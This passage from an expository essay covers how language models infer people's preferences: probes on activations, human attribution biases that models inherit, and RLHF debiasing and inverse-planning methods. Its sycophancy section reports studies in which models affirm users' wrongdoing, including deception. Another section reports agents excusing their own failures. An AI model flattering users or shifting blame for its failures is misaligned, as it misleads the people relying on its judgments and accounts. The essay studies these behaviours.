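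Whether the disagreement matters depends on what the assistant can do. If it must either keep or remove the cake, and both mistakes are equally bad, it should remove the cake when the probability of a lapse is above one half. Under that rule, it would keep the cake given six of the twelve answers and remove it given the other six. Rewording or translating the plain question doesn't change the decision for any model, but switching from Model B to Model C does, and so does asking Model A or B to answer as the therapist.

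If the assistant can ask her, with the same 0.25 penalty for asking as in the dinner example, it should ask whenever the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. Nine of the twelve answers lead it to ask. Model A's answers to the plain question in both languages still lead it to keep the cake, and Model C's answer as the therapist still leads it to remove the cake.

Suppose the order was for a nonrefundable flight instead of a cake, and the models gave the same twelve answers. The assistant can submit the order or hold it until morning. If submitting an order she would regret is nine times as bad as holding one she wanted, the assistant should hold the order whenever the probability of a lapse is above 0.1. All twelve answers are above 0.1, so it should hold the order whichever prompt or model is used.

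### Reading beliefs from activations

An engineer might hope to avoid choosing a prompt by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers have partly worked out how models track simple beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories in which two characters each change the state of an object and may not see what the other does. For example, Ann might fill a cup with tea while Ben fills a jar with jam. The model stores tags that link Ann, the cup and the tea. When asked what Ann believes is in the cup, it uses the tags to find the right state and then retrieves the word "tea". If Ann can see Ben, a further lookup updates her beliefs to include what he did.

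The usual tool for reading such information is a linear probe. Researchers collect the activations $z$ for many stories, label each story 1 or 0, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{label} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

comes close to the labels. They then test the probe on new stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study that did this with two models of about 7 billion parameters. Its probes could read separately what a character believed and what was true in the story. The researchers also steered the models by pushing their activations along the probes' directions. This changed the models' performance on tests of reasoning about minds, including tests that the probes had not been trained on, so the models were probably using the information.

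Attributions read from activations still depend on the prompt. In follow-up work that the survey describes, the representation of the character's belief changed with prompt variations that should have made no difference, while the representation of what was true in the story stayed fairly stable.

Yu and colleagues extended probing to five small models' judgments of responsibility and blame. They trained probes for five factors: whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it and had a duty to prevent it. In the three best models, the probes for intention and duty approached 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Strengthening either factor tended to raise the models' ratings and weakening it tended to lower them, as psychological theories of blame predict. At 60 percent of the way through the models' layers,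 33 of the 50 combinations of model, judgment and factor moved the ratings in the predicted direction on significantly more than half of the questions. Even these combinations could fail on many questions.

Information that a probe can read doesn't always control what a model does. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model move through a grid to collect a key and open a door. Before the model started reasoning, a probe could read with perfect accuracy whether the model was holding the key. But the activation edits they tested gave little control over its moves, while transplanting reasoning from another decision could redirect them. Although the probe read the model's own beliefs about its situation, not a character's, the result shows why probing needs to be combined with steering.

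### Whose labels the probe learns

In a false-belief story such as the one about the chocolate, the plot determines the label, and hardly anyone would dispute it. But somebody has to judge motives and mistakes before a probe can learn them.

Yu and colleagues count an action as intentional if the person did it deliberately, whether or not they wanted the outcome. Some theories of blame instead apply the word to the outcome. Under Yu and colleagues' definition, the woman eats cake intentionally whether she likes it or is failing to keep to a diet, so even a perfect probe for intention would give the same reading in both cases.

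Their benchmark also leaves out the hardest questions, the ones on which reasonable judges differ. The two experts initially agreed on about 87 percent of their ratings, and Yu and colleagues discarded the rest, which is sensible for measuring accuracy.

*CoSToM* (2026) uses a method that needs no separately trained probe. It copies activations from a model that has read a dialogue into a second copy of the model, which then answers questions about what the speakers believe, want and intend. The second copy may apply its own folk psychology when it answers, and researchers still need someone's judgment of the correct answers to score it.

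Suppose a therapist and a critic each label a thousand late-night purchases as "wanted" or "lapse", and an engineer trains one probe on each set of labels. Each probe could match its own labeler on 90 percent of new purchases, yet the two could still classify many of those purchases differently, and their scores wouldn't show which probe was right.

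## Which human attribution biases do models inherit?

The therapist and the critic could also make the same mistake. If both tend to blame character for what circumstances explain, the two probes will agree about many purchases and be wrong about them. Comparing prompts, models or labelers won't expose an error that nearly every writer makes. Psychologists have found several such errors in experiments on how people explain one another's behavior, besides the tendency to assume that others choose rationally. Researchers have since looked for some of these errors in language models, though rarely by asking a model what a person wants.

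### Character and circumstance

The best-known of these errors is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to overrate a person's character and underrate their situation when explaining what they did. Simply Psychology's *Fundamental Attribution Error* describes a 1988 experiment in which Gilbert, Pelham and Krull asked participants to form an impression of someone whose situation clearly constrained their behavior. Participants who were also doing a second task ignored the constraint and judged the person's character more extremely, while the rest adjusted for it. The researchers concluded that people infer character automatically but need effort to correct for the situation.

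This error can badly distort inferred values. Suppose a man's firm expects everyone in on Saturdays, so that status seekers work 95 percent of Saturdays and other employees work 90 percent. Seeing him work ten Saturdays in a row then multiplies the odds that he seeks status by only 1.7. An observer who forgets about the firm's expectation might think that employees who don't seek status would work only 30 percent of Saturdays. That observer would multiply the odds by about 100,000.

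The existing tests on models don't show how often they make this error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test in which the model reads about a controversial action, either as the person who did it or as an observer, and rates one explanation based on character and another based on the situation. The score is the difference between the two roles. A model that always blamed character, equally in both roles, would score zero even though it would be making the error the test is named after.

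*Talent or Luck* compares three Llama models with about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The two smaller models tended to attribute outcomes, especially failures, to luck or the difficulty of the task, while the largest tended to attribute them to causes within the person. The models come from three different releases, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. The trend also doesn't show that larger models make more errors, because such causes are sometimes the right explanation.

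Faces are a clearer case because they are poor evidence of competence. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models judged competence from faces, apparently more strongly than people do. The result held both on a nine-point scale and in forced choices, but some prompts told the model to rely on its instincts when unsure.

### Excuses for oneself

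Someone who arrives late tends to blame the traffic, while the people waiting blame laziness. Psychologists call this difference actor-observer asymmetry. Bertram Malle's 2006 review of 173 studies found almost no asymmetry on average, but did find it for bad events.

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 accounts of failed tasks, which GPT-5.1 had written to leave the cause unclear. For example, a program that timed out might have had bad code or a slow server. In half of the accounts, an AI agent failed a human user, whose instructions may have been unclear. In the other half, one agent planned the work and another carried it out. Each model judged every account twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, each time choosing between an internal and an external cause.

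| Model | Human user: excuses only itself | Human user: excuses only the other | Two agents: excuses only itself | Two agents: excuses only the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 1% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 1% | 23% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 4% | 29% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 4% |

All six models excused themselves more often than the other party in both settings. If they were only inconsistent, they would have excused both about equally often. Li and colleagues report that changing roles produces the asymmetry in over 20 percent of cases for most models. This is true when both parties are agents, but only two models exceed 20 percent when one party is a human user. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 accounts with a human user. Li and colleagues don't explain this,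 but training an assistant to please its users could produce it.

Every account concerned an AI agent's failure, so we can only guess whether the models would explain people's actions in the same way. If they would, their explanations would depend on whose voice they answer in. Suppose a man misses his daughter's match. A model answering as him would tend to blame roadworks, while a model answering as his wife would tend to conclude that the match mattered little to him.

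### The chairman and the environment

In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a profitable program, knowing that it will affect the environment and saying he doesn't care. Most people judge that he intentionally harmed the environment if the program harms it, but that he did not intentionally help it if the program helps, although his attitude is the same in both stories. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) explains this Knobe effect by a tendency to see suffering and infer that somebody intended it.

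An early test on GPT-3.5 produced answers too uniform to analyze as planned. According to *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), the model gave the chairman maximum blame for harm in every run and maximum praise for help in 516 of 520, whereas Knobe's participants thought he deserved hardly any praise.

Most studies of attribution bias test only finished assistants, so they can't show whether a bias came from pretraining or post-training. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested models before and after fine-tuning. It used 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring whether it does. Each model answered every scenario 283 times, rating how intentional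 the side effect was from 0 to 10.

| Who judged | Harmful side effects | Helpful side effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B, before | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
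| Gemma 2 27B, after | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Fine-tuning increased the gap in every model. In this table, only the two Gemma models amplify human biases, although Raimondi and colleagues write that models often do. The human figures come from only 22 people, who judged 20 of the scenarios.

The models may have learned the effect from text even though it was nearly absent before fine-tuning. A raw text predictor may not treat the prompt as a request for a considered rating, in which case it would give middling numbers to everything. The original davinci did not treat its prompt as such a request when a commenter repeated Armstrong's test. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry was already latent in the models and that fine-tuning brought it out by rewarding consistent judgments.

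They also removed the effect by running a scenario through the early layers of the original model and the later layers of the fine-tuned one. With the best choice of layer, the gap fell to 0.03 or less in Llama, Mistral and the smaller Gemma, and scores on general tests hardly changed. But for the scenarios, they report only the gap for these combined models, and a model that had stopped distinguishing any of the scenarios would also have a gap of zero.

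The Knobe effect matters for inferring values because people usually want what they bring about intentionally. Suppose a man works on Saturday to meet a deadline, knows that his daughter will be disappointed, and gives it no thought. A model with this bias may infer that he is willing to hurt her. If his absence instead lets her practice the drums in an empty house, the same model does not infer that he wanted to help her. The model infers different reward functions in the two cases, even though his reward function is the same and only the effect on his daughter has changed.

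### The self that observers approve of

In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that people are more likely to see someone's "true self" in behavior they consider morally good than in behavior they consider bad. Observers with different moral values therefore disagree about which behavior expresses a person's true self.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this bias on language models. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) is instead about how models prefer to describe themselves. The gap is unfortunate, because an engineer who asks whether a woman really prefers salad is asking nearly the same question as Newman and colleagues. A model with this bias would tend to classify what most writers approve of as her preference and what they disapprove of as her lapse.

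An easy test would give a model two cases. In the first, a man says he values his family but works every weekend. In the second, a man says he values his work but spends every weekend with his family. Words and behavior conflict in the same way in both cases. If the model says the first man is failing at what matters to him and the second has discovered what matters to him, its answers depend on which behavior it approves of.

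The same bias could have influenced the participants who inferred that someone preferred the vegetarian cafe despite visiting the donut store more often. They may have been correcting for temptation, as the researchers believed, or they may have thought better of people who eat vegetables. A version of the experiment in which salad is the temptation would help separate these explanations.

### Outsiders, and one's own blind spot

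In 1979, Thomas Pettigrew described the ultimate attribution error, the tendency to blame character rather than circumstances when a member of another group behaves badly. *A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning* (2026) turns this into a test for models. It counts an answer as biased if the model infers someone's ability, personality or intention from their group alone, or unreasonably credits their achievements to outside help.

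The language that models learn from contains the bias. According to *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, people describe the bad behavior of outsiders more abstractly. They might write that an outsider "is violent" but that a friend "hit someone", and only the first implies that the person will do it again. *Talent or Luck* found that three models' explanations of success and failure favored dominant groups. An assistant with this bias could attribute one man's late-night cake to a hard day and another's to a lack of self-control, and so be quicker to overrule the second man.

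People also see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University, most doctors who receive gifts from drug companies agree that gifts unconsciously influence what other doctors prescribe, but believe their own decisions are unaffected.

*What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us* (Bentley, Evans and Naughtin, 2025) compared how people and models rate others when asked about such biases. Both rated people with less education, money or social status more negatively, and the models did so significantly more. This is evidence of prejudice about who is biased, but it doesn't show whether a model underestimates its own biases. A direct test would have a model answer as one of the doctors, then as a colleague judging that doctor, with the same gifts and prescriptions.

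The blind spot matters most when an assistant compares accounts. If the weekend worker and his wife each explain his absence, a model with this blind spot would find less self-deception in whichever account it was writing.

### The reasons people give

Much of what people write about their own behavior is meant to justify it, such as resignation letters, apologies, appeals against parking fines and posts asking strangers to take their side in an argument. A model trained to predict this text learns which reasons people give for their actions, and these can differ from the reasons that moved them.

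Suppose that half the men who cancel a family weekend have a deadline and half want to impress a superior. Of those with a deadline, 90 percent mention it in their message home. Of those who want to impress someone, 80 percent claim to have a deadline. Then 85 percent of all the messages mention a deadline. Given such a message, the probability that the man had a deadline is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

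A good text predictor has to learn the 85 percent figure, but an engineer who wants to know why the man stayed at work needs the 53 percent figure, which can't be worked out from the messages alone. A model could estimate it from other text, such as colleagues' gossip or memoirs written years later. But learning to spot lies would not be enough, because people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, as the shoppers were about the stockings.

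Psychologists have also found that people adjust their opinions to fit what they have already done, especially if they believe they had a choice. *Kernels of selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o for this tendency. The researchers had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked for its opinion of him. *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's opinion shifted toward the position it had argued, and shifted further when the researchers gave it an apparent choice of which side to write.

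The essay was still in the model's context when it gave its opinion, so some of the shift may only be a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text. That tendency doesn't explain as easily why the shift was larger when the model had an apparent choice. The model may have learned from human text how people's opinions follow their actions, as well as how people word their excuses. If so, when it writes in the voice of the man after his fiftieth weekend at the office, it may describe a love of work that he acquired only to justify being there.

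### Copying a choice that the text calls biased

Psychologists report people's biased choices and label them as biased, so a model trained on their papers could learn the label along with the choice. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) argues that models copy the choice despite such labels. It reports four studies on GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, with 100 separate sessions for each model in each condition.

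The first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. The prompt included a report that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, or the reverse. The model then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the fixed sum was 10, the model lost nothing by following people's preference, and it did so in 37.5 percent of sessions. It still followed their preference in 17 percent of sessions when the fixed sum was 5.

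In the next study, people had merely preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Since anyone would take the larger amount, this doesn't show that they like Tenits. Yet the models favored Tenits about as strongly as before, and in every session GPT-4o inferred in its explanations that people liked the currency they chose. GPT-4o had done well on the similar candy bag problem when it reasoned before answering.

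The wording of the prompt may explain part of the failure. It stated that people "tend to treat them differently" and then gave the choices as examples. A human reader might also assume the examples were meant to show a preference for Tenits, but Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't test any people.

The other two studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on losses. Someone offered a coin toss that wins \$6 or loses $L$ dollars will accept if

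$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda L > 0, \quad \text{so} \quad L < \frac{6}{\lambda}$$

In the third study, the models read about a fictitious experiment in which people were either loss-averse or drawn to gains. Qwen's average $\lambda$ was about 0.93 after it read about people drawn to gains and 1.74 after it read about loss-averse people. GPT-4o's average rose less, from about 1.07 to 1.24. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made no significant difference, although the small sample was much weaker evidence about people in general.

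Only the last study used text that called the choices biased. The models read the abstract of one of three scientific reviews, which had estimated people's $\lambda$ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and then made their own choices. GPT-4o's average $\lambda$ was 1.79 after the review with the highest estimate, so it would typically refuse to risk \$4 to win \$6. Its average was 1.04 after the review with the lowest estimate, so it would typically risk \$5 to win \$6. With no abstract, it was 1.09. Qwen's average varied only between 1.05 and 1.17. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead of the abstracts, the effect was smaller, with an average of 1.52 after the review with the highest estimate and 1.08 after the one with the lowest.

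This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The prompt in the last study told the models to answer "using only the information provided", which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to choose as the people in the review had chosen. The study also didn't test a version of the abstracts without the word "bias", so it can't show whether the label reduced the copying. Finally, the models were choosing for themselves, and a model might copy loss aversion in its own choices but still describe it as a mistake when asked about somebody else's.

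An assistant that makes decisions for someone is in between these cases. If a man asks it to invest his savings, it might correctly explain loss aversion to him and then refuse good investments because people usually refuse them.

### Whose side the assistant takes

When a user describes a quarrel, the assistant gets one person's justification and has to decide how much of it to believe. Researchers often test this with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (2025) tested eight models on such posts and found that they affirmed the writer's behavior in 42 percent of the cases where readers had judged it inappropriate. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when the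 user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) still relies on figures of 49 to 51 percent for this difference, though it may have changed with newer models. The paper also notes that companies commonly tune their consumer chatbots to be warm and supportive, so tests run through a programming interface may not measure what ordinary users get.

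Reddit's readers are an imperfect standard because they also hear only one side. A better test is to give the model the same conflict from each person's point of view. If it judges that a husband was right to work on Saturday when he tells the story, and that his wife was right to resent it when she does, it is agreeing with whoever is speaking.

Models could have learned to side with users partly from text, in which friends often side with friends, but post-training clearly encourages it. *Social Sycophancy* found that the human preference datasets used in post-training reward this behavior. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) calls sycophancy a direct consequence of instruction tuning and compares it to people's habit of giving answers that others will like. Users also trust flattering models more, so training on their approval can strengthen sycophancy.

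An assistant that infers values may record a rationalization as a fact. If the weekend worker writes that he had no choice, a model that accepts this account will conclude that he values his family and that his employer is the obstacle. If his wife asks about the same weekend, the model may conclude that he values his career. Talking to a flattering model can also change the evidence about what users value. In the study of eleven models, such conversations made users more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

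### Asking for a correction

Human text also contains the psychological research that exposes these biases. A model trained on descriptions of Knobe's chairman and the doctors' gifts can describe both errors, so a defender of Armstrong's proposal might ask it to correct for them.

Simply telling models to avoid a bias has worked poorly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling models to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference to their tendency to associate their own names with good words and a rival's with bad ones. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model to ignore a biasing fact, such as someone's sex or the user's opinion, failed and sometimes backfired. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*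 (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models can pass direct tests of prejudice and still show it in indirect ones, so a model's right answers about a bias don't show that the bias is gone.

Changing the model's input works better. In the self-blinding study, the model made fairer decisions when it could consult a copy of itself that had never received the biasing fact. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) added the writer's goal and the message's context to prompts about social media posts, which reduced bias and improved accuracy in three open models. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o decide about all the coin tosses together, it copied people's choices only where it lost nothing by doing so.

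Training can also help when the right answer is known. Li and colleagues built tasks in which an agent failed either because it lacked the necessary evidence or because it reasoned badly from sufficient evidence. They trained a small model to argue from its assigned role, then argue against it, and then decide. On questions about financial reports, the model identified the cause of the failure 71 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the best of the larger models they tested. Its verdict still changed with its role in 12 percent of cases.

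All these methods need a standard for what counts as a bias. In the self-blinding study, a fair decision is the one the model would make without the biasing fact. This standard works for an applicant's sex, which shouldn't affect who gets a job, but not for a man who refuses wine at every dinner, because a model that isn't told his religion may conclude that he dislikes the taste. Replacing "eats cake" with "option A" would prevent a model from judging the woman by what it approves of, but it would also prevent the model from using what it has learned about cake, diets and regret, which was the reason for consulting it.

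Engineers can find a standard for judging a model's attributions more easily for some biases than for others. A firm's rules settle whether a man works weekends because he has to. No such fact shows whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Some philosophers, including Knobe, have argued that moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of intention, so people aren't making a mistake when it affects their answer. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that removing biases doesn't always improve decisions.

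Loss aversion counts as a bias because a lost dollar and a gained dollar are worth the same. But a man who would lie awake for a week over a loss and hardly notice an equal gain might not want his assistant to correct his loss aversion.

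## Systems that use a language model to separate preference from error

Assistants can learn people's loss aversion and other biases during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The assistant then learns to produce high-scoring answers. If people prefer an answer because of a bias, the reward model learns to favor answers that reflect that bias.

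Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to find biased comparisons, so that the reward model learns less from them. They assume that people have true preferences and that bias can hide them. Their method is close to Armstrong's proposal, since it uses a language model to judge which choices were mistakes.

### Turning suspicion into a weight

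RLHF usually relies on noisy rationality, with one β for every comparison. If the reward model gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is $\text{logistic}(\beta(r_1 - r_2))$, where $\text{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Horter and colleagues instead give each comparison its own β:

$$\beta = \text{logistic}(k(\theta - D))$$

Here $D$ is the language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the preference. The threshold $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, $\beta$ is about 0.95 for a comparison with $D = 0.2$ and about 0.02 for one with $D = 0.9$.

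Because β is never negative, the reward model can give a suspect label little weight but never reverses it. In the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The method gives their answer almost no weight, but doesn't treat it as evidence for the correct answer. This wastes information when the language model is right about the bias, but loses only a good label when the language model is wrong.

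A single β can't do the same job, however low it is. Suppose that three people choose the biased answer to a question and one chooses the correct answer. Let $\Delta$ be the correct answer's score minus the biased answer's. If all four labels have the same β, the best fit gives the correct answer a one in four chance of being preferred, so

$$\Delta = -\frac{\ln 3}{\beta}$$

That is −1.1 when β is 1 and −11 when β is 0.1, and the biased answer wins in both cases. If the correct label instead has a β of 0.95 and the three biased ones have 0.02, the best fit minimizes

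$$-\ln \text{logistic}(0.95\,\Delta) - 3 \ln \text{logistic}(-0.02\,\Delta)$$

which gives $\Delta \approx 3.6$, and the correct answer wins although three people out of four rejected it.

The estimate $D$ concerns the answer a person chose as well as the question. Someone with statistical training may get the Linda problem right, and Horter and colleagues want the reward model to learn from that person. In one of their tests, the final model gave the correct answer 54.6 percent of the time when they scored only the chosen answer. It did so 9.4 percent of the time when they scored only how likely each question was to provoke a bias, about the same as with a fixed β.

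### Annotators who are usually wrong

Horter and colleagues took questions from two benchmarks that researchers had written to test for biases. No human annotators took part in the experiments. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions on 8 biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias, from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, has 30,000 cases on 30 biases. Horter and colleagues left out its cases on stereotyping, which they considered a social bias.

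They reduced each question to two answers, one biased and one not, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A judge language model estimated $D$ for each label. They then trained a second model, Mistral 7B, on the resulting rewards and counted how often it chose the unbiased answer to new questions.

| Mistral 7B | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% | about 41% |
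| Trained with the same β for every label | about 1.8% | about 9–10% |
| Trained with β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The method greatly outperformed a fixed β, but a fixed β was bound to fail once most of the labels favored the biased answer, so the comparison with the untrained model is more informative. On CogBias, the method beat the untrained model by 25 percentage points, even though most of the training labels were wrong. On BRU, the gain of 8 points was not statistically significant, because there were only 21 test questions. Choosing between the two answers at random would also have scored about 50 percent.

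A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8 to 60.0 percent on CogBias. Mistral's score depended on how biased the simulated annotators were. It was 82.7 percent when they chose each answer equally often and 53.5 percent when they favored the biased answer five to one. We don't know which of these ratios is closest to that of real annotators, and real annotators wouldn't be equally biased on every question.

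The average of 67.6 percent covers biases with very different results. The judge was more than 85 percent accurate on 21 of them, and for each of these the method beat the fixed β by over 80 points. For the four on which the judge was less than 55 percent accurate, the improvement was at most one point. A nearly random judge did not make the model any worse, which Horter and colleagues find reassuring, but the model had little room to get worse because it almost never chose the unbiased answer with a fixed β.

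The results also suggest that models recognize biases more easily than they avoid them. Mistral 7B chose the unbiased answer 42 percent of the time, while the judge for CogBias, an instruction-tuned Mistral model of the same size, identified the more biased answer in 82 percent of pairs. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers had corrected the judge's errors with labeled examples. Still, the gap fits the finding that models copy choices even when they are labeled as biased in the text. Horter and colleagues expect that models learn to recognize biases from their training text, as Armstrong would predict.

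### What the judge needs to be told

For some biases, the judge for CogBias tended to pick the unbiased answer as the more biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias to identify those biases, then reversed the judge's scores for them. If a judge gets only 4 of the 20 examples right, reversing its scores makes it get 16 right.

That correction resembles the mirror image in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A judge that is nearly always wrong provides as much information as one that is nearly always right, but someone else has to determine which kind it is. Each set of 20 examples is used to answer that one yes-or-no question for one bias, so the 29 remaining biases needed 29 bits. This supports the reply that little remains to be chosen. It also supports the warning that a few bits can matter a great deal, because without the correction the reward model would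 have treated the biased labels as reliable and ignored the sound ones wherever the judge was nearly always wrong.

BRU did not need this step. Its judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, gave the biased answer the higher score in 98 percent of pairs. Better judges may therefore rarely rank a pair in the wrong order, though Horter and colleagues still needed the benchmark's answers to check this.

The correction also requires knowing which bias each question tests. A benchmark supplies that information, but an everyday choice, such as what to order for dinner, doesn't come labeled as a test of present bias. The CogBias judge also had to say which of two answers was *more* biased, which makes sense only if at least one of them is biased. If someone simply prefers one unbiased answer to another, the judge still has to call one of them more biased.

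The benchmarks also define what counts as a true preference. CogBias uses the answer that scores as least biased on its own measure of bias. That measure can miss the error it is meant to detect, as it does for the fundamental attribution error. In the Linda problem, the unbiased answer is correct whatever anyone prefers. But a man who sits through a bad play because he paid for the ticket may be committing the sunk cost fallacy, or he may dislike waste. The experiments can't show which explanation he would endorse, because their annotators were simulated and had no preferences.

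Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defense for errors of logic but a weaker one for present bias, where experiments can show that a person's evening and morning preferences conflict but not which should get less weight.

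Suppose she compares two menus on thirty evenings and always prefers the one with cake. The invented estimates given earlier for the probability that she really prefers salad were 0.2 in her own voice, 0.6 in a therapist's and 0.8 in a critic's. Using them as $D$, with $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, gives each comparison a β of 0.95, 0.27 or 0.05, respectively. With the settings that Horter and colleagues used for CogBias, $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.40$, her thirty choices count almost fully if the judge answers as she would and hardly at all if it answers as the therapist or the critic would. Near that threshold, a rewording that moved $D$ from 0.37 to 0.42 would halve β, from 0.71 to 0.35.

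If the judge rates her dinner choices as unreliable, the reward model learns very little about what she wants for dinner, and it still doesn't learn that she wants salad. The assistant has to rely on what other people prefer. That is a safer error than concluding that she wants the opposite of what she chose, but it doesn't help her keep to a diet unless she supplies other evidence, such as what she says in the morning.

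### Proposing preferences and calculating the odds

In the inverse planning system that Gelpí and colleagues built, the language model proposes preferences and predicts actions, as in the example of the walk past the closed restaurant. Bayes' rule is then used to calculate how probable each preference is, given what the person did. The system doesn't use the language model to judge whether a choice was a mistake.

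In a larger test, Gelpí and colleagues used ten routes and seven language models. They compared the results with the answers of a program that calculates the ideal answer, and when they used GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.94. Doing the final calculation outside the model helped some smaller models considerably, because they were bad at the arithmetic.

The ideal answer depends on the program's planner, which assumes that a walker expects each restaurant to be open with a probability of 95 percent, takes the most efficient path to the favorite, and makes a random move 1 percent of the time. The planner allows for false beliefs but not for temptation, so the woman who meant to eat at the vegetarian cafe and gave in at the donut store would look like someone with different tastes. A correlation of 0.94 therefore shows that GPT-4o can reproduce an interpretation that treats walkers as nearly rational,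 not that this interpretation is right about people. Gelpí and colleagues had no human answers for these routes. They infer that people would agree with the program because a similar one succeeded on an earlier task.

On 300 questions about what someone searching an apartment is looking for, people answered 74.0 percent correctly, GPT-4 alone 34.0 percent, and GPT-4 with inverse planning 67.5 percent. GPT-4 with inverse planning did better than people when the searcher's beliefs had been updated, by 80.4 to 65.0 percent. It did worst when the searcher had a false belief, answering 46.6 percent correctly, compared with 76.7 percent for people and 42.7 percent for GPT-4 alone.

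Another experiment is more encouraging because it tests whether a model mistakes circumstance for character. A woman planning a surprise party for a colleague needs to know what food the colleague likes. She sees the colleague eat four meals, three of which the colleague doesn't especially like but eats because she is ill or nothing better is available. The colleague was a simulated character, so the researchers knew her tastes. Asked directly, GPT-4o put 62 percent of the probability on her liking plain or comfort food and only 5 percent on two of her true preferences, Thai and Indian food. With inverse planning, those two received 37 percent. The method estimates how likely each meal would be in that situation, so a meal that anyone would have eaten there hardly changes the estimate of her tastes.

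Assumptions are easier to inspect in inverse planning than in a single number $D$, because an engineer can read the list of hypotheses and check whether "she likes cake but is trying to diet" is on it. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may generate biased or stereotyped hypotheses. Estimates of how likely each action is are another weak point, since GPT-4o predicted that gamblers would be far more rational than they were.

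### Learning from behavior with known rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a program on behavior with known rewards, using neither a language model nor a theory of how people choose. The behavior can follow any pattern, provided that the program later sees the same kind. Under that condition and some technical ones, the paper proves that with unlimited data the program's reward estimates become as good as the behavior allows.

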